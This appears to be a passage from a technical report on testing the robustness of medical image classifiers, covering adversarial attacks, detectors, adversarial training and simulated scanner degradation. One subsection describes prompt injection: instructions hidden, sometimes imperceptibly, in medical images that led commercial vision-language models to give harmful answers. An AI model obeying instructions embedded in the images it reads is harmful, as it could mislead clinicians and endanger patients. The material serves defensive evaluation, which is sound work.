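AutoAttack deals with part of this problem by running four attacks that fail for different reasons. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, a paper from 2026 on a neighbouring subject, lists the four components:

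- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and maximises the usual loss;
- the same search aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss built from a ratio of differences between class scores;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class;
- Square Attack, which changes square blocks at random and keeps whatever helps, without using gradients.

In the toy example, multiplying all scores by 100 leaves a ratio of differences unchanged, so the loss based on it would still supply a direction. Square Attack would also work because it needs only the model's outputs. However, the ratio uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores, so it cannot be computed for a model with only two classes, such as "pneumothorax" and "no finding", and the tester has to replace the component that uses it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes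 AutoAttack, which Mouton and colleagues also used, as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for this kind of robustness.

AutoAttack is still a fixed set of attacks, and its designers could not anticipate every defence. If a device denoises its images or screens them for tampering, the tester needs an adaptive attack, which targets the whole system with knowledge of that step. Carlini and colleagues put adaptive attacks first in their widely used 2019 checklist of precautions, which also includes using diverse attacks and checking that they have converged. A simple test of convergence is to double the number of steps. If robust accuracy falls further, the original attack had not converged.

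An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. If one attack leaves 70% of images correctly classified and another leaves 65%, they may fool the model on different images, and perhaps only half survive both. Robust accuracy also needs a confidence interval. If 120 of 200 images survive, robust accuracy is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 67%. This interval accounts for the choice of images but not for variation between training runs. In the experiments of Rodriguez and colleagues, a ResNet-32 for skin images kept 41.83% of its answers under PGD, with a standard deviation of 15.77 points between repetitions, so the result for one trained copy is a poor guide to the result for another.

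These precautions matter for the same study's main recommendation. Rodriguez and colleagues advise hospitals without expertise in defences to choose the smallest network that performs well enough. A five-layer network kept 88.37% of its answers on attacked chest X-rays, whereas a ResNet-50 kept 0.83%. However, these figures come from the attack budget at which the gap between networks was widest, and both attacks in the study depend on gradients. It would be worth running a gradient-free attack on the small network before anyone buys a device on this advice, to see whether the network is robust or its gradients are merely of little use to PGD.

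### Attacks without access to the model

The danger from outsiders depends on how well attacks transfer between models and on what an outsider can learn by submitting images. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent transfer studies. It used four collections of medical images and seven networks. Four of the networks were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and three were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare every patch with every other. With seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, the study covered 3,500 combinations.

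Single attacks transferred between networks of the same family about 81% of the time. An attack that combined the gradients of several substitutes reached 92.3%, close to its white-box rate of 93.4%. Transfer rates varied less between vision transformers (91.1 to 93.4%) than between convolutional networks (72 to 82.4%), and ResNet-50 was the hardest convolutional network to fool. Raising the budget 16-fold increased the success rate of transferred attacks on convolutional networks only slightly, from 75.5% to at most 79.0%.

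Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate and perturbation size measure separate things, and that studies should report both. The advice is good, but the flat line has a simpler explanation. The researchers used all seven networks with weights learned from everyday photographs and did not fine-tune them on medical images. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer after the perturbation was wrong. A network that had never learned to tell tissue types apart would give mostly wrong answers anyway. Random guessing is wrong 89% of the time with nine categories and 80% with five. If most of the errors were there before the attack, the perturbation budget could not matter much. Without the same networks' error rate on unaltered images as a control, the 92.3% can't be taken as an estimate of how often an attack would transfer between working diagnostic models. The 2018 results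 of Finlayson and colleagues are older and cover only one network design, but their models could do the task.

An attacker who can submit many images and see the model's scores does not need a substitute model. Tsai, Lin and Lee (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, searched for single pixels that change the diagnosis when altered. Trying every colour at every position in a 224 × 224 image would take more than 841 billion attempts, so they used an evolutionary search. It starts with 100 random candidates, each with a position and a new pixel value, mixes them to produce 100 more, and keeps the better one of each pair. They report that this method could turn most medical images in their datasets into adversarial ones.

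A one-pixel attack limits the number of pixels changed but not how much the chosen pixel can change. The researchers also resized their images to 224 × 224, so an attacker working on a full-size X-ray would have to change much of the block of original pixels that becomes one pixel after resizing. The search runs for up to 100 rounds of 100 candidates, which can mean some 10,000 submissions for one image. A hospital could make the attack a good deal harder by limiting repeated submissions or using a device that returns only "flagged" or "not flagged".

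### Attacks that redraw the image

PGD treats pixels as independent numbers, and the pattern it adds need not resemble anything an X-ray machine could produce. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) restricted the search to images that a generative model is likely to produce. They used Stable Diffusion, a model trained to remove noise from images, with a text description guiding the result.

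The attack encodes an X-ray in Stable Diffusion's compressed form, adds noise, and has Stable Diffusion remove the noise, guided by a short prompt that contains one made-up word with no fixed meaning. It then runs the classifier on the redrawn X-ray and adjusts the text encoder, which changes the numerical meaning of the prompt, so that the next version pushes the classifier further towards a wrong answer. The generator and the classifier stay unchanged. This is a white-box attack because it needs the classifier's gradients.

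For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.389 with one classifier, from 0.756 to 0.565 with a second and from 0.678 to 0.403 with a third. With several diseases at once, the AUROC fell from around 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49. In every case, the AUROC ended lower than under the gradient-sign method, PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The redrawn images also scored better on standard measures of similarity to the originals.

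The comparison doesn't show that diffusion attacks are stronger than the older ones, because the baselines were probably badly set up. PGD did less damage than the single-step attack in three of the six comparisons, which should rarely happen when PGD has the same budget and enough steps. On one atelectasis classifier it lowered the AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, whereas white-box PGD lowered the AUROC of all three of Finlayson and colleagues' classifiers to 0.000. The study does show that a search confined to plausible-looking X-rays can still find ones that degrade a classifier's performance.

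Pal and colleagues also had a clinician compare the diagnostic content of the images before and after the attack. The clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of the multi-disease images. In the remaining quarter of the multi-disease images, the attack had apparently changed what the X-ray showed, so a classifier that changed its answer may have been right. By this report's definitions, those are manipulated images rather than small perturbations, so they should not count as evidence that the classifier is fragile. A pixel budget would have prevented most of this ambiguity. Testers who use a generative attack need a clinician to check the images, and preferably more than one, as Pal and colleagues say.

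### Outlines, reconstructions and image quality

Segmentation models outline an organ or a lesion rather than return a diagnosis, and a wrong outline can lead to a wrong measurement. Tsai and colleagues describe an attack by Ozbulak and colleagues on models that outline skin lesions and the optic disc, the area of the retina that doctors measure to check for glaucoma. The attacker chooses a shape and adds a mostly imperceptible perturbation to the image that makes the model draw it. Because the false outline looks realistic, a user who sees only the outline has no obvious reason to doubt it.

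Reconstruction models work at an earlier stage, turning a scanner's raw measurements into an image. Antun, Renna and colleagues found in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI* (2020) that tiny, almost undetectable perturbations could produce severe artefacts in images reconstructed by neural networks. This may be worse than fooling a classifier, because the radiologist and every later model receive the damaged image and there may be no clean version to compare it with.

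Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a model that helps hospitals choose the radiation dose for CT scans. The model takes scans of a phantom, a plastic block with small cylinders inside, and predicts how confident a person would be that a cylinder is present and where they would point to it. If the cylinders remain visible at a lower dose, hospitals can use that dose for patients. A systematic error in the model could affect the dose or image quality of many scans, although no patient's diagnosis depends directly on it.

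Balli and colleagues used 30,000 images and trained five copies of the model on different parts of them. A single gradient-sign step changed the predicted confidence in up to about 75% of cases. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded in 52% of cases for the confidence score and 55% for the location. The 52% is surprisingly low because this attack has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it should succeed almost every time against an undefended model. That it succeeded in only half the cases, and less often than a single crude step, suggests that its optimization worked poorly. One possible reason is that the model returns a single number, which the researchers had to convert into four artificial class scores before running the attack.

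### Adversarial training

After Balli and colleagues trained the model on adversarial examples, the success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 52% to 7%. It was 13% for a version also trained against attacks on the location. The model's agreement with human observers did not measurably decline. However, the attack had failed on about half the images even before this training, so the 7% success rate doesn't prove that the other 93% are safe. Results from the single-step attack support this caution. It almost never succeeded at budgets up to about 0.01, but still changed about 60% of the confidence scores at around 0.1. PGD and AutoAttack, which the study did not use, would be the natural next tests.

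Balli and colleagues first added a fixed set of adversarial images to the training data, then repeated this with new images from each retrained model. This did not improve robustness. Only examples that the program generated during training, against the current version of the model, had any effect. The difference matters when assessing a vendor's claims, because "we trained on adversarial examples" can describe either method.

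The loss of ordinary accuracy that Mouton and colleagues measured on small images also occurs on larger ones, and its size varies considerably. In experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues, a chest X-ray ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96.90% to 89.90%. On retinal scans, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly, while a ResNet-32 trained the same way classified only 62.77% correctly.

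Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, found that how much adversarial training reduces AUROC depends partly on the amount of data. The reduction was clear on small collections of knee MRI and lung CT images, and smaller with 191,027 chest X-rays. It disappeared when they gave the network separate normalisation layers for ordinary and adversarial images. These layers rescale the signals inside a network according to their typical average and spread, which differ between the two kinds of image, so a shared set of layers is a compromise.

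The resulting model also did about as well as a conventional one on 22,433 X-rays from another collection, though slightly worse for some conditions, such as an enlarged heart. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that most influenced each model, from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). For X-rays, the average was 0.57 for the conventional model and 2.69 for the adversarially trained one with two sets of layers. The maps were still far from reliable, but their improvement is perhaps a better reason to use adversarial training in a hospital than the threat of attacks, because it applies to every patient.

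Han and colleagues observed that the model behaves very differently when it switches between the two sets of layers. An incoming X-ray carries no label showing whether someone has altered it, so a device must either use one set for every image or have some way to choose between them. Accuracy measured with the ordinary set and robustness measured with the adversarial set would describe two different devices, so a tester should insist on both figures for the configuration the hospital will run.

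### Cleaning images and detecting attacks

Adversarial training requires retraining the model, which a hospital usually can't do with a product it bought. Input purification leaves the model unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation from the image first, for example by blurring or compressing it. Pal and colleagues tried both on a multi-disease classifier whose AUROC had fallen from 0.799 to 0.444 under the diffusion attack. Gaussian smoothing raised it to 0.458, JPEG compression to 0.465, and adversarial training to 0.536, still far below the original level. Even against PGD, the best simple filter raised the AUROC only from 0.496 to 0.533.

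An attacker who knows about the filter can run PGD through the filter and the classifier together, because smoothing is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels and its gradient is easy to compute. JPEG compression includes rounding, which hides the gradient, but an attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the direction of each step. More elaborate denoisers have the same weakness. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* points out that denoising and detection give no guarantee when they fail to remove or detect the perturbation.

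Detectors flag suspected attacks and leave the image unchanged. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose one that needs no training. It adds faint random noise to an incoming image and compares the model's scores before and after. The noise should hardly affect the score of a genuine image. They argue that in an attacked image, it disrupts the delicate perturbation and moves the score back towards the correct class. The detector reports an attack if the score moves by more than a set amount.

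The researchers tested the detector with four attacks on three networks, using chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. On average, it detected 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. These figures exclude images the model misclassified before any attack and attacks that didn't change the diagnosis. Excluding failed attacks is reasonable because they do no harm, but a hospital can't sort its images that way in advance. When the researchers included all 624 chest X-rays for one network, the detector flagged 86.1% of the attacked versions. They also compared several noise strengths on the test images, which tends to make the final result look slightly better than it would on new images.

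False alarms are a bigger practical problem than missed attacks. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images have been altered. The detector would catch about nine of them but also flag about 300 genuine images, so only about 3 in every 100 alarms would be real.

The paper's boldest claim is "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" against the detector, but Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska did not try one. They argue that an attack that resists noise is hard to create, but the toy model suggests otherwise. An attack moved that model's score by 1.0. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 at each pixel, the strength they found most useful overall, would typically move it by 224 × 0.001 × 0.03, or less than 0.01, which is too little for the detector to flag. Real networks are nonlinear, so noise can matter more, especially if the altered image lies only just beyond the decision boundary. The experiment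 made this more likely because its iterative attacks stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. An attacker who knew about the detector would continue past that point and look for a perturbation that keeps the average score of many noisy copies on the wrong side. Finlayson and colleagues did something very similar in 2018 when they averaged over positions and rotations to make their patches work anywhere.

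Similar claims have failed before. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten detectors they examined, using attacks designed for the purpose. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did the same to thirteen defences, most of which their inventors had already tested against adaptive attacks. One of the thirteen was a detector that added noise to an image and measured how the model's outputs shifted, which is very close to the 2026 proposal. This doesn't prove that the new detector will fail, but the 94.8% applies only to attackers who don't know the detector exists, and there is no evidence yet for the claim about adaptive attacks.

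### Instructions hidden in images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. A doctor might give it a CT slice and ask whether there is a lesion in the liver. The model can also read words in the image, but it can't reliably distinguish labels from instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone writes an instruction into the image, and the model may follow it instead of describing the scan. The attacker only needs to be able to change the image before the model receives it, and doesn't need gradients or access to the model's parameters.

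In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested four commercial models that were current at the time: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Reka Core and GPT-4o. They ran 594 attacks and found all four models susceptible. Some instructions that were too small or faint for a person to readily notice still led the models to give harmful answers about medical images. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), whose team includes two of the oncology researchers, extended this work to surgery in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*.

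Outside medicine, Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, developed a way to place text in images inconspicuously. The attack worked particularly well on large models and needed little computing power, and Zhu found it had advantages over gradient-based attacks on such models. Large models are presumably more vulnerable because they are better at reading faint text and following the instructions in it.

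The pixel budget that defines most of the tests above is of little use here. Text can be faint enough to fit within a small ε, but it works through its meaning, so a model that resists PGD at the same budget may still follow it. Medical images also contain legitimate writing, such as a patient's name, a left or right marker, or a measurement, so rejecting every image with text would exclude a large share of ordinary work. A hospital could erase all writing before the image reaches the model, but that is a form of purification and would need to be tested to see whether faint text survives it.

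In a reasonable test based on the natural patch, the tester prepares three versions of each image with known findings: one without added text, one with harmless text, and one with an instruction of the same size and contrast that contradicts the image. If the model misses more lesions only in the last version, the instruction caused the misses. If it also misses more with the harmless text, the writing may just be covering something or distracting the model.

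*When Background Matters* (2026) presents a gradient-based attack that transfers to models whose parameters the attacker does not have, and its targets include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models output free text, so the researchers could not judge an attack by whether it crossed a threshold. Instead, three medical interns, supervised by a senior expert, compared each model's answers to the original and altered images. They scored the attacks from 1, for a change that was obvious or harmless, to 5, for one that was imperceptible and produced clinically harmful text. This takes longer than counting wrong labels, but it distinguishes a reworded sentence from a missed tumour. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and companies replace such models every few months, so a tester has to record the exact version and repeat the test when it changes.

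## Tests with noise, blur and other image degradation

Medical images can also degrade without an attacker, such as when a patient moves in the scanner, a radiographer lowers the radiation dose, or a tissue slide is out of focus. To measure how much degradation a model tolerates, a tester takes good images with known findings, simulates each fault that the equipment produces at several strengths, and plots performance against strength. Each good image yields dozens of degraded ones with the same label, so a hospital can run the test on a small collection of its own. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (Highton, Chong and colleagues, 2024) describes CT tests designed for buyers who have only a few local scans and no access to the model's parameters.

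Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024), in *MedMNIST-C*, and Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, compiled lists of faults for most common kinds of medical image. For each fault, the tester can apply a generic image filter or try to imitate how the fault arises:

| Images | Typical faults | Generic filter | Closer imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Low dose, streaks from metal, movement | Add noise to each pixel | Add noise to the X-ray measurements, then reconstruct |
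| MRI | Movement, uneven brightness | Blur the image | Move the patient partway through the raw data |
| X-ray | Poor exposure, scattered rays | Change the brightness | Reduce the photon count, then apply the machine's contrast adjustment |
| Tissue slides | Uneven stain, poor focus, bubbles | Shift the colours, blur | Vary each dye separately |
| Any | Heavy compression | Compress the file | The same |

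A compression filter does to an image file what hospital software does, but a brightness filter can be quite wrong as a simulation of poor exposure. Digital X-ray systems usually rescale brightness automatically, so an underexposed X-ray tends to come out grainy rather than pale, and a model that passes a brightness test may still fail on it.

Some faults are specific to one department. In pathology, *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* includes stray threads and greasy fingerprints on the glass. According to *GrandQC*, virtually every scanned tissue slide has several artefacts. When an artefact causes a wrong answer, there is often no warning, because the model has to output one of a fixed set of answers, which rarely includes "unknown".

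### Reading a severity curve

Here are two invented models, tested on undamaged images and at five severities of the same fault:

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 75% | 60% | 79.4% |
| Model B | 81% | 80% | 80% | 79% | 79% | 79% | 79.4% |

Mean performance under corruption is the average over the five severities, which is 79.4% for both models. The relative drop is the loss as a share of clean performance. It is (92 − 79.4)/92, or 13.7%, for model A and 2.0% for model B. Model A is the better choice up to severity 3, although its larger relative drop makes it look much less robust than model B.

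Neither summary shows where a model stops being safe to use. To find that point, the hospital needs to set a minimum accuracy before the test. If the minimum is 85%, model A's safe range ends between severities 2 and 3, and model B has no safe range. In practice, the hospital should set minimums for sensitivity and specificity at the operating threshold instead, for the same reasons that overall accuracy is a poor measure of robustness to attacks.

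The plain mean also gives every severity equal weight. Highton and colleagues instead weight noise levels by how often they occur in the hospital's own scans. If 70% of a clinic's images are at severity 1, 20% at severity 2, 8% at severity 3 and 2% at severity 4, model A's expected accuracy is 88.8%.

Testers decide for themselves what a label like "severity 3" means, and their definitions vary a lot. In *Assessing Lesion Segmentation Bias of Neural Networks on Motion Corrupted Brain MRI* (2020), "severe" movement is a rotation of up to 3 degrees with a shift of up to 4 pixels. In *Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction* (2025), "mild" movement allows rotations of 5 degrees. Cui and colleagues instead adjust each fault until the image's structural similarity to the original (SSIM, where 1 means identical) falls into a fixed band, from 0.90–0.98 at severity level 1 to 0.50–0.59 at level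 5. This makes noise and blur more comparable, but SSIM averages over the whole image, so erasing the thin edge of a collapsed lung would barely change it.

It would be better to tie the levels of degradation to what a doctor can still read. In *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI* (2026), two senior radiologists graded movement as mild if landmarks such as the border between grey and white matter stayed clear, and as severe if structures like the brainstem became uninterpretable. A hospital that would repeat a scan with severe movement anyway has little reason to reject a model for failing on it.

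### Simulating the scan itself

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and counts the photons that arrive. If N photons arrive on average, the count varies by about √N, so the relative error is about 1/√N. Suppose the scanner sends 100,000 photons along each ray, and about 13,500 get through at the level of the lungs but only 90 across the shoulders. The errors are about 0.86% and 10.5%. At a quarter of the dose, they double to about 1.7% and 21%.

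Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics*, give a simple formula for turning a standard-dose measurement into a low-dose one:

p_low = ln( I₀ / (Poisson(I₀ · e⁻ᵖ) + electronic noise) )

Here p is how strongly the body weakens the ray at standard dose, I₀ is the number of photons sent at low dose, and Poisson(…) draws a random count with the given average. Software then reconstructs the image from the noisy measurements, which spreads each error along its ray. The noise therefore forms streaks and clumps, and is heavier in some parts of the image than others.

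A generic filter adds independent noise of the same strength to every pixel. If its strength matches the average of a real low-dose scan, it adds too little noise across the shoulders and too much elsewhere. The texture also differs, because real noise can form clumps. A network that averages over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter of its strength, but a clump as wide as the block keeps its full strength and may look like a small nodule. The filter can therefore make a model seem safer than it is. It can also make a model seem less safe than it is, because independent noise contains fine speckle that a real scan may lack and that may disrupt a network for no clinically relevant reason.

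MRI scanners record an image as spatial frequencies, line by line, over minutes. If the patient turns their head halfway through, some lines come from the old position and some from the new, and the combined image has ghostly repeated edges. A blur filter smears edges but doesn't create these ghosts. The 2020 brain study did create them, by mixing raw data from the two positions. How much damage a 3-degree turn does also depends on when it happens during the scan.

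Even physical simulations are incomplete. *Physics-Aware Motion Simulation* (2023) shows that simulated movement produces different artefacts when unevenness in the magnetic field is included. Liu and colleagues consider their formula an oversimplification. A more complete CT method also models the filter that shapes the X-ray beam and the scanner's automatic adjustment of the current, but it requires raw measurements and calibration data that hospitals often can't get. A common workaround is to estimate the raw measurements from the finished image.

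Simulating noise physically takes more effort and does not always improve results. Highton and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which training a lung nodule classifier with physically simulated noise worked no better than training it with Gaussian noise. But testing a claim such as "safe down to a quarter of the usual dose" still requires a simulation whose noise levels correspond to actual doses.

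### Results on full-size CT scans

Bloom, Mathai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes*, produced such a curve with slices of 512 × 512 pixels, the usual size in clinical CT. They simulated scans of 61 patients at five reduced doses, using a validated tool that reproduces the texture and uneven spread of CT noise. Two experienced radiologists had verified 4,878 lymph nodes on the original scans. One model was trained only on full-dose scans and another on scans at both full and reduced doses.

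| Dose | Sensitivity, full-dose training | Precision, full-dose training | F1, full-dose training | Sensitivity, mixed-dose training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.8% | 70.7% | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| 75% | 83.5% | 71.4% | 77.0% | 84.5% |
| 50% | 82.6% | 72.7% | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 79.1% | 74.8% | 76.9% | 83.1% |
| 10% | 70.4% | 77.8% | 73.9% | 79.0% |
| 5% | 60.0% | 79.3% | 68.3% | 73.8% |

Precision is the share of reported nodes that are real, and F1 combines it with sensitivity. When the dose drops from full to 25%, the model trained on full-dose images misses 1,020 nodes instead of 786, but its F1 barely changes because it also reports fewer false positives. This model meets a minimum sensitivity of 80% at half the dose but not at 25%. Training on mixed doses lets the model meet that minimum at 25%, though this result is probably too favorable because the same tool generated the noise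 for both training and testing. At a tenth of the dose, some small nodes are no longer clearly visible, so a radiologist might miss them too.

The score threshold can affect how many cancers a model flags more than the radiation dose does. Peters, Solomon and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation*, tested a commercial, FDA-approved model that scores lung nodules from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. All 196 nodules in the study were malignant. At the original dose, 58.2% scored 9 or 10, the high-risk group, compared with 52.0% at a simulated 5% of that dose. When any score above 4 counted as suspicious, the model flagged 95.9% at the original dose and 94.4% at the reduced dose, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clinic that uses the model to rule cancer out could therefore tolerate noisier scans than one that uses it to rule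 cancer in. The study included no benign nodules, so it couldn't measure how many false alarms the lower threshold would cause.

At 5% dose, 29 nodules moved to another risk group, 22 of them to a lower one. The mean score fell only from 8.5 to 8.2, so a reader looking at the mean alone would have missed most of these changes.

Some models are less sensitive to dose. *Development and performance evaluation of a deep learning lung nodule detection system* reports stable detection across noise levels, although the tests used phantoms rather than patients.

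Liu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on standard-dose scans had a sensitivity of 0.571 for malignant nodules on real low-dose scans. Training it instead on artificially degraded versions of the standard-dose scans raised the sensitivity to 0.743. These figures correspond to 20 and 26 of 35 nodules, a difference of only six. The best degraded versions came from CycleGAN, a network that learns to make images from one collection resemble those from another. CycleGAN had learned what low-dose scans look like from a set that included the test patients' scans, though not their diagnoses. The low initial sensitivity is still concerning, but a larger test is needed to establish whether simulated training data helps.

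### Benchmarks for many kinds of image

MedMNIST-C applies the faults in its list at five severities to 12 public datasets, with images of 224 × 224 pixels. Di Salvo and colleagues trained five network designs on clean images and averaged the balanced accuracy over all datasets:

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Relative error (AlexNet = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 |
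| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 59.9 |

The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, clearly did best under corruption, although VGG16 was more accurate on clean images. For each type of corruption, the last column divides the network's rise in error by the rise for AlexNet, an old design, and then averages these ratios. If a corruption hardly affects AlexNet, the ratio becomes huge because the denominator is tiny. This is presumably why VGG16 gets a worse score than AlexNet despite losing fewer points, and why ResNet-50 ranks below DenseNet-121. Anyone comparing products should ask for the raw percentages.

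The benchmark also shows that training on the faults used in a test can inflate the result. Di Salvo and colleagues added simulated faults to the training images of a ResNet-18. The AUROC rose by 9.2 points when the test used the same faults, but by only 4.0 on average when it used different categories of fault, about the same as with RandAugment, a generic augmentation method (3.9). If a vendor has trained a model on a public benchmark's faults, testers should therefore include a few faults that are not in the benchmark.

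Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, objected to MedMNIST-C's low resolution and built a successor, MediMeta-C, from larger images, with seven generic types of corruption. The general-purpose model CLIP classified about 18% of blood cell images correctly with or without corruption, so it could appear robust only because its accuracy was already too low to fall much. Their own model, tuned on a few clean medical images, made less than a third as many errors as CLIP on clean pneumonia X-rays from MedMNIST, but 13% more errors than CLIP once they added Gaussian noise.

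Cui and colleagues' benchmark is broader, with 40 faults, 28 of them specific to one kind of image. They emphasise that 9 of the 15 most damaging faults for segmentation were medical, but the segmentation tests used only 19 faults, so the top 15 includes most of those tested. One fully fine-tuned model, MedSAM, lost an average of 0.021 in overlap with the correct outline under generic faults and 0.026 under medical ones, a small difference. Losses were much larger when vision-language models had to locate a structure. MedGemma's accuracy on this task fell from 65.4% to 22.3%.

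Benchmarks disagree about how best to adapt a large model. Cui and colleagues found that models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, lost almost twice as much segmentation performance as fully retrained models. In *MoPET* (2026), LoRA was among the most robust methods for classification. The effect of the method also depends on the starting network, so a hospital can't infer a product's robustness from the method alone. With the network DINOv3, the loss was 4.52 points after full retraining and 29.91 after another form of partial training.

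Benchmarks that use small images can misjudge the effects of noise and blur. Averaging every hundred pixels of an X-ray into one cuts independent noise to a tenth, so a benchmark that adds noise after shrinking may test far more noise than would reach the model. Small images can also understate the harm from blur. A blur three pixels wide can hide a hairline lung edge in the original, but shrinking removes most of the blur along with the edge itself. Some of the datasets also have few images. The breast ultrasound test in MedMNIST has 156, so an accuracy of 80% has a margin of about 6 points either way. These benchmarks are useful for comparing network designs with little computation, but they aren't enough to set a safe dose or focus range for a device.

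### Probabilistic robustness

A severity curve gives results at a few chosen strengths. Probabilistic robustness replaces them with one probability, the chance that the model still gives the correct answer after a random perturbation drawn from a stated distribution D:

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from D

The tester estimates probabilistic robustness (PR) by sampling. If the model classifies 950 of 1,000 randomly degraded copies of an X-ray correctly, PR is about 95% for that X-ray. Averaging over patients loses information, since an average of 90% could mean that the model classifies 90% of the copies of every X-ray correctly, or that it always misdiagnoses one patient in ten and classifies the rest correctly.

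*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, from July 2026, applied this measure to two networks and six kinds of corruption. Although the title is general, the experiment used only the tissue slides of PathMNIST. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly. ResNet-50 did slightly better on clean images, but not under every corruption:

| Corruption | PR, ResNet-18 | PR, ResNet-50 |
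|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Increased brightness | 62.84% | 67.91% |
| Reduced brightness | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

Both networks also performed relatively well on images with stain deposits or pixelation. The weakness to blur is plausible and worth checking in any slide-reading product. The percentages are hard to use because the study does not state how strong the corruptions were or how many random versions of each image it tested. For example, the 40% result for motion blur could have been 80% if the blur had been milder.

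A high PR is not evidence that a model resists adversarial attacks. In the toy model from the discussion of random noise, the patient's score is more than a hundred standard deviations of the noise from the threshold. Any practical test would therefore measure PR as 100%, but an attack with changes of the same size reverses the diagnosis.

The same gap appears in trained networks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on seven non-medical image collections. Adversarial training usually improved resistance to both random and worst-case perturbations but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. Methods aimed only at random perturbations kept clean accuracy and resistance to random perturbations high but left the models easier to attack.

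## Tests on images from other hospitals, scanners and patient groups

A simulated fault changes one property of an image but not the patient or the diagnosis. When a model moves to another hospital, the scanners, the patients and the people who write the diagnoses can all change at once. A test on that hospital's images includes changes that nobody thought to simulate, but its result is harder to explain.

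The simplest kind of distribution shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in how the images look. A hospital might replace its X-ray machine with one whose software sharpens edges more, so the thin line of a collapsed lung appears bolder than in the development data.

The disease can also become more or less common, which is called prevalence shift. If a hospital takes a pneumothorax model developed on emergency patients with chest pain and runs it on routine X-rays before surgery, far fewer of the patients will have a pneumothorax.

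In an annotation shift, people assign labels differently. One hospital may record a pneumothorax only if a CT scan confirmed it, while another counts every report in which a radiologist mentions the possibility. An X-ray with faint signs of pneumothorax can then be negative in one collection and positive in the other, so either answer from the model is wrong by one collection's labels.

### What disease frequency does on its own

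Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two clinics. Each clinic examines 1,000 patients, and the disease affects 10% of them at clinic A and 1% at clinic B.

| | Clinic A (10%) | Clinic B (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Patients without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 90/180 = 50% | 9/108 = 8.3% |

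The model is equally good at both clinics, but a radiologist at clinic B would find eleven of every twelve alarms false and might start to ignore them. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC do not reflect this problem, because none of them depends on what share of patients are ill. The share of correct alarms that a vendor reports therefore means little unless the vendor also states the prevalence.

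### External validation

External validation means running the finished model on images from patients at sites that contributed nothing to its development. Before the test, the tester locks the model's parameters, preprocessing and operating threshold, and records the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. The tester reports results separately for each site, scanner type and major patient group, because a good average can hide a clinic where the model fails.

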